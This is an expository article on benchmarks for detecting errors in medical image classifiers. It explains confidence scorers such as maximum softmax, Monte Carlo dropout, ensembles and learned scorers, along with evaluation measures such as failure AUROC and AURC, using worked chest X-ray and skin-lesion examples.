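# Benchmarks of confidence-based failure detection in medical image classifiers

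## What does failure detection mean for a medical image classifier?

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Every such network makes mistakes, and once a hospital is using it, nobody has the correct labels to check its predictions against. Failure detection is the attempt to identify these mistakes case by case, using only the information available at the time of prediction. This is usually done with a confidence scorer (or scorer), a function that gives each prediction a number that should be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. Cases with low scores go to a clinician. Researchers have proposed many scorers, mostly in general computer vision, and between 2021 and 2024 several groups built benchmarks to compare them on medical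 images.

### From X-ray to decision

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) includes a pneumonia task in its benchmark. The task has 26,684 chest X-rays, and the classifier must decide whether each one shows the kind of opacity that pneumonia causes. The network takes each image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs two raw numbers (logits), one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If an image's logits are 1.6 for "opacity" and 0.4 for "no opacity", the probability of opacity is e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.4), or about 0.77, and the probability of no opacity is about 0.23. The classifier therefore predicts opacity.

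The system then gives the prediction a confidence score. The simplest scorer uses the probability of the predicted class, here 0.77. This scorer, called maximum softmax, is the standard baseline; others calculate the score differently. The system then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, it accepts the prediction. If the threshold is 0.80, it withholds the prediction and sends the X-ray to a clinician, a step known as referral. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for an image x, a scorer g and a threshold τ: output the prediction if g(x) ≥ τ and filter the case out otherwise.

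The confidence threshold is separate from the cut-off that decides the label. On the pneumonia task, Bernhardt and colleagues set the label cut-off so that the classifier gave false positives on 20% of the validation images without opacity. The confidence threshold is applied after the label is decided. A hospital can choose it using a set of labelled images to meet a practical target. Jaeger and colleagues give the examples of filtering out only 20% of cases or leaving at most 5% errors.

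A failure is a prediction that differs from the reference label, the answer that radiologists, a biopsy or some other trusted source gave for the image. Failures can be frequent even when a classifier has a high AUROC, a measure of how well it separates images with and without a finding (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its average AUROC was 0.847, yet 64% of its positive predictions on images from the same hospital were wrong according to the reference labels. Some of these predictions may have been correct but counted as failures because of label errors, since the makers of the collection extracted the labels from written reports.

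A threshold sorts every case into one of four categories. The counts below are hypothetical, based on a classifier that correctly labels 900 of 1,000 X-rays.

| | Accepted (confidence at or above the threshold) | Referred (confidence below it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | 770 correct predictions used | 130 needless referrals |
| **Prediction wrong** | 30 silent failures | 70 failures caught |

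Coverage is the share of cases whose predictions the system accepts, here 80%. A silent failure is a wrong prediction with confidence high enough to be accepted. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which discusses image classifiers in general, explains that deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors raise no alarm. Raising the confidence threshold turns some silent failures into referrals, but it also lowers coverage and gives clinicians more work. A better scorer catches more failures for the same number of referrals. If the scores were random, referring 200 of the 1,000 cases would catch about 20 of the 100 failures and leave 80 silent, compared with 30 in the table.

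### Wrong predictions, unusual inputs and calibration

Two related tasks are often confused with failure detection. One is out-of-distribution detection, which identifies images that come from a different distribution than the training data. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) studies the clearest case, in which a chest X-ray classifier receives radiographs of other body parts. A network that can output only chest findings has no correct label for a knee, so each out-of-distribution image here is also a failure. The same is true in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), where a network trained to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung receives X-rays of fractures.

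In ordinary practice, detecting out-of-distribution images is different from detecting failures. A classifier may be given a scan of a patient with a pacemaker when its training images contained none. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) recreates this situation with chest X-rays to test out-of-distribution detectors. The classifier may still correctly report the fluid around this patient's lungs, but a perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag the scan anyway, and a clinician would spend time on a case that needed no help. The classifier might also miss a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on an otherwise unremarkable film from the usual machine. The same detector would not flag this film, because nothing about it is foreign to the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*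 (2022) explains that, for safety monitors in general, rejecting unusual inputs that the model handles well makes the system less available, while accepting familiar inputs that the model gets wrong makes it less safe.

The best choice of method may depend on whether the aim is to detect artefacts or to find the classifier's failures. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) tested 16 detection methods on both tasks, using skin images that contained a ruler and breast ultrasound images that carried annotations. Methods that compare an image's internal features with those of the training set were typically better than methods based on the network's output at detecting the rulers and annotations, but comparatively worse at finding failures. The artefacts could also push the classifier towards high confidence, although a ruler has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

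Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a single score is poorly suited to detecting both foreign images and classification failures. A softmax probability expresses how clearly one of the known labels beats the others, so a borderline but ordinary image gets a low score. That is a mistake when the aim is to find foreign images, but it is roughly what failure detection needs, since many errors should fall on borderline images. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that what counts as an outlier is highly subjective when the image changes but its correct label does not. For example, people could disagree about how blurred an X-ray must be to count as an outlier, but whether the classifier got it wrong can be checked against a reference label.

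Failure detection also differs from calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. This is useful to a clinician who reads the score itself. Referral instead requires wrong predictions to have lower scores than correct ones, whatever the exact values are.

Bernhardt and colleagues show the difference with a simulation of two models that make identical predictions. Each case has its own probability p of a correct prediction, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 1 reports p as its confidence. Model 2 reports 0.9 + 0.1p, so its confidence is never below 90%, although it is right only half the time. Over 10,000 simulated cases, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen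 correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.82 for both models, because they rank the cases in the same order. A hospital using Model 2 would need a higher threshold, say 0.98 instead of 0.80, but would refer the same patients. Model 1's AUROC is well below 1 even though its confidence is the true chance of success in every case, because a prediction with a 70% chance of being right is sometimes wrong.

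A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated without helping to detect failures. If a classifier is 90% accurate, for example, a scorer that assigns 0.9 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for referring one patient over another.

### Where failures come from

Many failures occur on in-domain images, which come from the same kind of patients, scanners and sites as the training data. These images can be ambiguous. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, built one of their tasks from CT images of lung nodules that four readers had each rated from 1 to 5 for malignancy. They labelled a nodule malignant if its average rating was above 2. A nodule that averages 2.25 is therefore labelled malignant and one that averages 2.0 benign, though a classifier or a radiologist probably could not reliably tell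 them apart.

Other failures result from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data at deployment. Bungert and colleagues study three kinds. One is corruption shift, which is damage to the image such as blur, noise or wrong brightness. In one of their examples, brightening a close-up photograph of a malignant skin lesion made it look lighter and smoother, like a benign one, and caused a silent failure.

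The other two kinds, acquisition shift and manifestation shift, come from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which describes how a disease changes the patient's anatomy and a scanner then turns that anatomy into an image. In acquisition shift, the same anatomy gives a different image because the scanner, resolution or protocol differs. Bungert and colleagues simulate this by pooling three public chest X-ray collections and holding one out as the new site; in the example they show, the X-rays from the new site are blurrier. In manifestation shift, the same diagnosis takes a different physical form. To simulate this, they leave keratoses, a family of rough skin growths, out of the training data and then test on them. The benign keratoses have the rough surface and irregular shape that marked malignant lesions during training.

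According to Castro and colleagues, developers can reduce acquisition shift by aligning images and normalising their intensities, but correcting manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. They also list shifts in the patient population, in how common the disease is and in how annotators assign labels.

Shortcuts and hidden subgroups are harder to see, because the images may come from the usual hospital and the usual machine. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The best-known example in chest radiology is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in its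 test set from ChestX-ray14. The classifier in the study reached an AUROC of 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without, a gap that was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

A hidden subgroup is a set of patients, not labelled in the data, on whom the classifier does much worse than its average. Patients with a pneumothorax and no drain form such a group, but hidden subgroups can also arise without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture classifier that found 98.1% of all fractures in a set of pelvic X-rays but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. They could measure the difference because a radiologist went back and labelled the fracture types. Such labels are usually missing, and the patient records may not help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the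 groups in which a classifier fails do not always match the fields available to developers, such as age, sex or site.

A patient can belong under several of these headings, and the list does not separate high-confidence errors from the rest. An ambiguous nodule should produce a score near the middle, but a missed pneumothorax without a drain might not, because the classifier could treat the absence of a drain as evidence against pneumothorax. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, argue that error detection based on calibration or out-of-distribution checks struggles with subtle in-domain errors like this one.

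### What a wrong prediction can do

Experiments suggest that a clinician who sees a wrong prediction may not catch the error. In a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI system was simulated, so these results measure how readers respond to supposed AI advice and do not estimate harm in a working clinic. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies,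 also cites recent studies that cast doubt on the premise that a human and an AI tool will correct each other's errors.

A classifier's errors can have physical consequences for patients. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings on chest X-rays, gives the example of software mistaking a shadow for a lung nodule, which may lead to a needless CT scan. If the software reports a pneumothorax that is not there, the patient may, in the worst case, be given a needless chest tube.

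If a triage tool acts alone and wrongly sorts an X-ray as normal, nobody may look at the image until the patient gets worse. Bernhardt and colleagues report that some triage systems therefore act only on high-confidence cases and pass the rest to people. The safety of this arrangement depends on the confidence scorer. When they wrote, most of the evidence on scorers concerned calibration, out-of-distribution inputs or shifted data, and little concerned errors on the ordinary medical images that make up most of what a deployed classifier receives.

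Their benchmark was meant to fill this gap. It compared maximum softmax with Monte Carlo dropout (running one network several times with random units switched off), deep ensembles (averaging several separately trained networks) and learned scorers (additional models trained to predict whether the classifier is right). Bungert and colleagues then extended the comparison to corrupted images, new sites and unseen disease variants. Both groups tested whether any of the more elaborate scorers separates wrong predictions from right ones more reliably than the softmax probability that the classifier already provides.

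## How does each scorer compute its confidence?

The simplest scorers compute confidence from only the logits or probabilities that the classifier outputs for the image. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and some related methods run several versions of the network and combine the results. Other scorers compare the network's internal features for the image with those for the training images, and learned scorers use an output that developers train to indicate confidence. Several of the formulas below measure uncertainty, so a high value means low confidence, and a system has to reverse the order of the scores before it applies a confidence threshold.

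### Scores from a single output

Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows a mole, a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a benign keratosis. For one photograph, it outputs logits of 3.00, 1.75 and 1.05, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The classifier predicts a mole, and maximum softmax uses the highest probability, 0.70, as the confidence, which takes no additional computation.

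*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made maximum softmax the standard baseline and showed why it should not be read as the probability that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes, the network's wrong predictions had an average maximum softmax of 0.80. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. The score still ranked the cases well, with a failure AUROC of 0.93, because correct predictions tended to score even higher.

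In the usual 32-bit number format, a network's highest softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. All such cases are then tied, so no threshold can separate them. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-10. Rounding errors occurred in 82% of cases, and switching to 64-bit numbers raised the failure AUROC of maximum softmax from 0.86 to 0.95. A comparison that uses 32-bit numbers can therefore make maximum softmax look worse than it is.

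Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With three classes, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The entropy for the skin photograph is 0.802.

DOCTOR also uses the whole output. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, derive it from an ideal rule. If somebody knew the true probability Pe(x) that the prediction for image x is wrong, the best policy would be to reject the prediction whenever the odds of an error, Pe(x) / (1 − Pe(x)), exceeded a threshold. Nobody knows Pe(x), so DOCTOR puts 1 − g(x) in its place, where g(x) is the sum of the squared probabilities. The quantity g has a simple meaning: if you drew two labels at random according to the classifier's probabilities,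 g is the chance that they would match. The score is

D = (1 − g) / g.

For the skin photograph, g = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so D = 0.46 / 0.54, or 0.85. A higher D means a less trustworthy prediction.

Granese and colleagues prove that Pe(x) lies between 1 − √g − Δ and 1 − g + Δ, where Δ grows with the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. If the two matched exactly, the true chance of error for the skin photograph would be between 0.27 and 0.46. But when a network is confidently wrong, Δ is large and the bounds allow almost any error rate. The proof therefore supports DOCTOR only where the probabilities are already roughly right, which excludes many silent failures. Another version of DOCTOR first shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises D, which requires the network's gradients and an extra backward pass for each image.

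With three classes, these scores can rank images differently. For example, one image might have probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Maximum softmax gives the second image higher confidence. Lower entropy and DOCTOR values mean higher confidence, and both are lower for the first image (0.69 against 0.95 for entropy, 0.98 against 1.27 for DOCTOR) because one of its classes has zero probability.

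Maximum logit skips the softmax step and uses the largest logit, which is 3.00 for the skin photograph. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 but raise the maximum logit to 8.00. The researchers who proposed this score argue that the overall size of the logits helps detect images from outside the training distribution, and that softmax discards this information.

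### With two classes, the softmax-based scores give one ranking

Maximum softmax, entropy and DOCTOR rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes and the label cut-off is 0.5. The predicted class then has a probability p of at least 0.5, and the other class has 1 − p, so p determines the whole output.

Entropy becomes −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its slope is ln((1 − p) / p), which is negative for every p above 0.5, so entropy always falls as p rises. For DOCTOR, g = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p). This always rises with p in the same range, so (1 − g) / g always falls. Some values show the pattern:

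| Maximum softmax (p) | Entropy | DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.923 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

On a binary task, all three scores therefore rank a single model's cases in the same order, so they lead to the same referrals and the same failure AUROC, and no benchmark can show that one is better than another.

Bungert and colleagues (2023) graded scorers by AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all coverages. On their two-class lung nodule task, maximum softmax and predictive entropy both had an AURC of 6.69% on in-domain images, 8.18% on corrupted images and 12.1% under manifestation shift. The two scores also matched in every column of the results for the two-class skin task. On chest X-rays, where the classifier chose among more than two classes, they differed slightly (15.3% and 15.5% in-domain).

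Granese and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the argument. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews that a classifier sorts into positive and negative, they report a failure AUROC of 84.4% for DOCTOR and 83.7% for maximum softmax. They also tested a second version of DOCTOR, (1 − p) / p, which is a rearrangement of maximum softmax and must give the same ranking for any number of classes. Yet on CIFAR-10 they report 68.5% for this version and 93.8% for maximum softmax. Since the rankings are the same, the gap probably comes from the thresholds at which they evaluated each score; they mention that the range of thresholds can affect their results. The small advantage on IMDb is therefore poor evidence that DOCTOR is better.

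The equivalence depends on the 0.5 cut-off. Bernhardt and colleagues used a different cut-off on their two binary tasks, so they left the entropy version of Monte Carlo dropout out of those comparisons. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier reports an opacity whenever its probability is above 0.30. X-rays with opacity probabilities of 0.35 and 0.60 are both labelled "opacity", with scores of 0.35 and 0.60. Entropy reverses their order, because 0.35 has the same entropy as 0.65. The predicted-class probability also jumps at such a cut-off. At an opacity probability of 0.31, the prediction is "opacity" with a score of 0.31. At 0.29, it is "no opacity" with a score of 0.71, although the two images are almost equally doubtful.

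Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, also leaves the order of images by confidence unchanged for two classes and a 0.5 cut-off. With three or more classes it can change the order, although Bernhardt and colleagues state that it has no effect on failure detection in general. For example, an image with logits of 0, −0.5 and −10 has a maximum softmax of 0.62, and one with logits of 0, −1.5 and −1.5 has 0.69. After the logits are divided by 2, the values are 0.56 and 0.51, so the first image now ranks higher.

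Maximum logit is not guaranteed to match the other scores even on a binary task, because it depends on the level of the logits as well as the gap between them. In practice it may come close, because standard training pushes the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. They often end up nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the larger one follows the gap.

### Monte Carlo dropout

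Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each pass switches off different units and the probabilities vary between passes.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave this procedure a theoretical basis. In Bayesian statistics, training data make some sets of weights more plausible than others, and a prediction should average over the plausible sets. Each dropout pass is an approximate draw from the distribution of plausible weights. In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani show that the argument applies to networks with dropout before every weight layer. Many image classifiers lack this, so Bernhardt and colleagues added dropout throughout their networks, with a 10% chance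 of switching off each unit.

The method adds little to the cost of training, but inference takes as many passes as the user chooses. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 and saw no notable improvement with more, while Jaeger and colleagues used 50. Four scores come from these passes:

- Mean softmax averages the probabilities over the passes and takes the largest average.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities.
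- Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual passes.
- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It is 0 when all passes give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

The table applies them to two skin photographs, with hypothetical outputs from three passes. The probabilities are in the order mole, melanoma, keratosis.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
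|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Pass 2 | 0.85, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Pass 3 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Average | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Mean softmax | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.802 | 0.898 |
| Expected entropy | 0.596 | 0.898 |
| Mutual information | 0.206 | 0 |
| DOCTOR, from the average | 0.852 | 1.174 |

For photograph A, the entropies of the three passes are 0.232, 0.526 and 1.030. Their average is the expected entropy of 0.596, and mutual information is 0.802 − 0.596 = 0.206. For photograph B, every pass has an entropy of 0.898, and mutual information is 0.

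The classifier predicts a mole in both photographs. If a clinic has time to check only one, it would check photograph B under mean softmax, because B's score of 0.60 is lower than A's 0.70. It would also check B under both entropies and DOCTOR. Under mutual information, it would check photograph A, for which one of the three passes predicted melanoma.

In theory, the two measures disagree because expected entropy captures ambiguity in the image itself, which more training data would not reduce, while mutual information captures gaps in what the network has learned, which more data could reduce. On this reading, photograph B shows a borderline lesion, and photograph A shows a kind of lesion that the network has not learned well. Mutual information should then be most useful for unfamiliar images. Jaeger and colleagues could not confirm this in their 2022 benchmark on general images. Expected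 entropy was generally better on in-domain images, as the theory predicts, but mutual information did not overtake it under distribution shift.

The two-class equivalence also holds for the averaged output, so mean softmax and predictive entropy rank binary cases identically. Expected entropy and mutual information can rank them differently because they depend on the individual passes. For in-domain lung nodules, Bungert and colleagues report an AURC of 5.80% for both mean softmax and predictive entropy, and 5.68% for expected entropy. On the skin task, all the dropout scores matched ordinary maximum softmax to the last printed digit. The equivalence does not explain that match, because dropout should change the probabilities themselves. Perhaps dropout had almost no effect on that network.

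### Ensembles and other ways to vary the weights

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks in place of dropout passes. Each network starts from different random weights, so training can lead to quite different solutions, whereas dropout produces variations on a single solution. The scores are calculated the same way, so if the three rows of probabilities for photograph A had come from three networks, all four scores would be unchanged. Bernhardt and colleagues built ensembles of three networks and used mean softmax as the confidence score.

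Training, storing and running an ensemble of three networks takes three times the resources of a single network. Using an ensemble also changes the classifier, because the averaged probabilities can favour a different label than a single member does. In the same benchmark, accuracy at naming organs in abdominal CT images was 0.902 for a single network and 0.921 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's scorer had a different set of failures to detect.

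The Laplace approximation produces a range of plausible weights from a single trained network. It places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the training loss. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight changes slightly, the more closely the data determine that weight and the narrower its distribution. The confidence score is the probability of the predicted class, averaged over this distribution.

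Describing the full distribution would be unmanageable, because a network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and a matrix of how each one varies with every other would have more than 100 trillion entries. Bernhardt and colleagues used the recommended shortcut, which treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and stores the curvature in a compressed form. They fitted the distribution after training and list no increase in inference time, since the image passes through the earlier layers only once.

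SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also constructs a Gaussian distribution, but it gets the width from training. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and they keep moving even when the network is performing well. SWAG records their positions, centres the distribution on the average position, and estimates the spread from how far the positions scatter. At inference, it draws several sets of weights, runs the image through each resulting network and averages the probabilities. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 draws, so inference took about as much computation as their Monte Carlo dropout. A hospital could not add SWAG to a finished classifier from a vendor, because the method needs its own training schedule, which Bernhardt and colleagues had to tune on validation data.

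### Distances in feature space

All the scores so far start from the network's final output. Just before that output, the network represents the image as a list of numbers called features. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a scorer can measure how close a new image's features are to those of the training images in each class.

TrustScore divides an image's distance to the nearest training image outside the predicted class by its distance to the nearest one inside it. If the nearest mole is 2 units away and the nearest lesion of any other type is 6 units away, a prediction of "mole" has a TrustScore of 3. A value below 1 means the image is closer to another class than to the predicted one. TrustScore works with an existing classifier, but it needs the features of the training images and must search through them for each new case. It also depends on the classes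 forming separate clusters. Bernhardt and colleagues found that it did poorly on two tasks, kidney cells and pneumonia, where the classes overlapped more.

The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its average. Granese and colleagues give the formula for a version that uses the vector of logits, f(x), in place of earlier features:

M(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

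Here μ_c is the average vector for the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary around their class averages. Dividing by Σ makes a deviation count for more in directions where training images hardly vary. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 16 if the standard deviation is 0.5. The method needs the training data once, to calculate the averages and Σ, and takes little compute afterwards.

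Unlike TrustScore, the Mahalanobis distance ignores which class the classifier predicted. An image close to the melanoma average gets high confidence even if the classifier labeled it a mole. This makes sense for detecting foreign images, the task researchers proposed the score for, but it is a disadvantage for detecting failures.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces softmax with a confidence based on distance. Developers train the network to place each image near the centre of its class. The predicted class is the one with the nearest centre, and the confidence is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance to that centre and σ controls how quickly confidence falls. An image at distance σ gets 0.61, and one at 2σ gets 0.14. DUQ needs only one pass at inference, but developers have to train a new kind of classifier, which may be less accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues could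 not find settings that made DUQ competitive on two of their six tasks. On breast ultrasound, for example, its accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary network.

### Learned scorers

ConfidNet is a small network that developers train after the classifier is finished. It uses the classifier's features for an image to estimate the true-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for mole, 0.20 for melanoma and 0.10 for a third class. Maximum softmax is 0.70 whatever the photograph shows, but the true-class probability is 0.70 if it shows a mole and 0.20 if it shows a melanoma.

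ConfidNet is trained to predict the true-class probability, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. This target is attractive because it cannot exceed 0.5 when the classifier picks the most probable class and is wrong. In that case, the chosen class has at least as much probability as the correct one. A scorer that knew the true-class probability exactly could therefore accept every case above 0.5 without any silent failures. Developers can calculate it for every training image because those images are labeled. For a new patient, ConfidNet has to estimate it from the same features the classifier used to choose its answer.

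ConfidNet also needs failures to learn from. Granese and colleagues point out that a well-trained classifier makes few errors, which leaves few examples for training any model that separates right predictions from wrong ones. The shortage also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet's measured performance fluctuated strongly from one epoch (one run through the training data) to the next. On CIFAR-10, they trained the classifier for 250 epochs and ConfidNet for another 220. ConfidNet adds little computation at inference because it reuses features the classifier already computed.

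Two other learned scorers are part of the classifier. One of them, Deep Gamblers, adds an output called the reservation alongside the classes. The network divides a total probability of 1 among the classes and the reservation, much as a gambler bets some money and keeps the rest. If the correct class receives p and the reservation receives r, the training loss is −ln(p + r/o), where o is a payoff that the developers choose.

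For example, a network that reserves nothing might give three classes 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If it reserves half, it gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. With o = 2.2, reserving half raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.64 when the first class is correct, but lowers it from 1.61 to 1.12 when the second is correct. Training therefore favours a large reservation on images that the network is likely to get wrong, and at inference a large reservation means low confidence. The payoff needs tuning, so Jaeger and colleagues repeated their experiments with at least four values on most datasets and chose among them using validation images.

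The confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor is a second output, c, between 0 and 1. Training mixes the correct answer into the prediction, so if the network gave the correct class a probability p, the mixture gives it cp + (1 − c). A lower c moves the mixture closer to the correct answer but increases a penalty of −λ ln c, where λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.20, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the total loss from 1.33 to 0.88. With p = 0.95, the same change increases it from 0.10 to 0.62. The network learns to output a low c when it would otherwise be wrong. At inference, the correct answer is no longer mixed in, and c serves as the confidence score.

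Deep Gamblers and the confidence branch add almost nothing to inference time. But they change how the classifier learns, so they can change its accuracy, and developers cannot add them to an existing classifier.

### Requirements and costs

The table compares each scorer with a single ordinary classifier that uses maximum softmax. The numbers of passes and networks come from the benchmarks by Bernhardt and colleagues and by Jaeger and colleagues.

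| Scorer | What it requires | Additional training or fitting | Additional work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, entropy, basic DOCTOR | Softmax probabilities | None | Negligible |
| Maximum logit | Logits | None | Negligible |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers | None beyond training with dropout | 10 to 50 passes instead of one |
| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained networks | One full training run per network | One pass per network (three in the benchmark) |
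| Laplace approximation | Weights and training data | Fitting after training | Little, if only the last layer varies |
| SWAG | Control over training | A special training schedule | 10 passes instead of one |
| TrustScore | Features of the training images | Indexing those features | A nearest-neighbour search |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features or logits of the training images | Class averages and a covariance matrix | Small |
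| DUQ | A classifier without softmax | Training a new classifier, with tuning | Negligible |
| ConfidNet | Features and labelled images | Training a second, small network | Small |
| Deep Gamblers | Control over training | Retraining, usually for several payoffs | Negligible |
| DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch | Control over training | Retraining with an additional output | Negligible |

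## How is a failure detector graded, and how can the grade mislead?

A hospital that has chosen a confidence threshold needs to know how many errors get past it and how many cases go to clinicians. Researchers who compare scorers usually don't know which threshold a hospital will choose, so they combine the results from all possible thresholds into one number. They can do this in several ways, which can rank the same two systems differently.

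### Grading at one threshold

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The threshold accepts 80% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| **Prediction wrong** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 76%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 40 / 760, or 5.3%, compared with 10% if the hospital accepted everything. This reduction requires clinicians to read the other 240 images, 180 of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

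Bernhardt and colleagues report the share of errors missed at a 20% false alarm rate, where a false alarm is a correct prediction that the system refers. They set the threshold so that 80% of correct predictions pass, then measure the share of wrong predictions that also pass. In the example, that share is 40%. If confidence were assigned at random, it would be 80%.

This measure does not show how much work clinicians do for each error they catch. If the classifier got only 10 of the 1,000 images wrong, the same percentages would mean 198 needless referrals and 6 errors caught. Clinicians would read 34 images per caught error instead of 4, although the scorer's grade would be unchanged.

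*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure called generalized risk, which is the share of all cases that are both wrong and accepted. In this example it is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. This is the chance of a silent failure for a patient who has just been scanned and whose case may still go to a clinician. Once the system has accepted a patient's prediction, the chance that it is wrong is the selective risk, 5.3%. Referring more cases can raise selective risk if the additional referrals are mostly correct predictions, but it can never raise generalized risk.

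### Grading across all thresholds

Failure AUROC is the chance that a correct prediction outranks a wrong one, with a tie counted as half. If the scorer in the example gave only two values, "high" to the accepted cases and "low" to the referred ones, 48% of the pairs of correct and wrong predictions would be in the right order and 44% would be tied, so the failure AUROC would be 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. A real scorer also ranks cases within the accepted and referred groups, which can raise or lower the failure AUROC.

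The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. At full coverage, it always ends at the classifier's overall error rate. AURC is the area under this curve. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, a random scorer gives a flat curve and an AURC of 0.10. A perfect scorer keeps the risk at zero until coverage reaches 90%, and then the risk climbs to 10% as the errors come in. With an error rate r, the area in this ideal case is

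AURC* = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r),

which is 0.0052 for r = 0.10. Even a perfect scorer therefore has an AURC above zero unless the classifier makes no mistakes.

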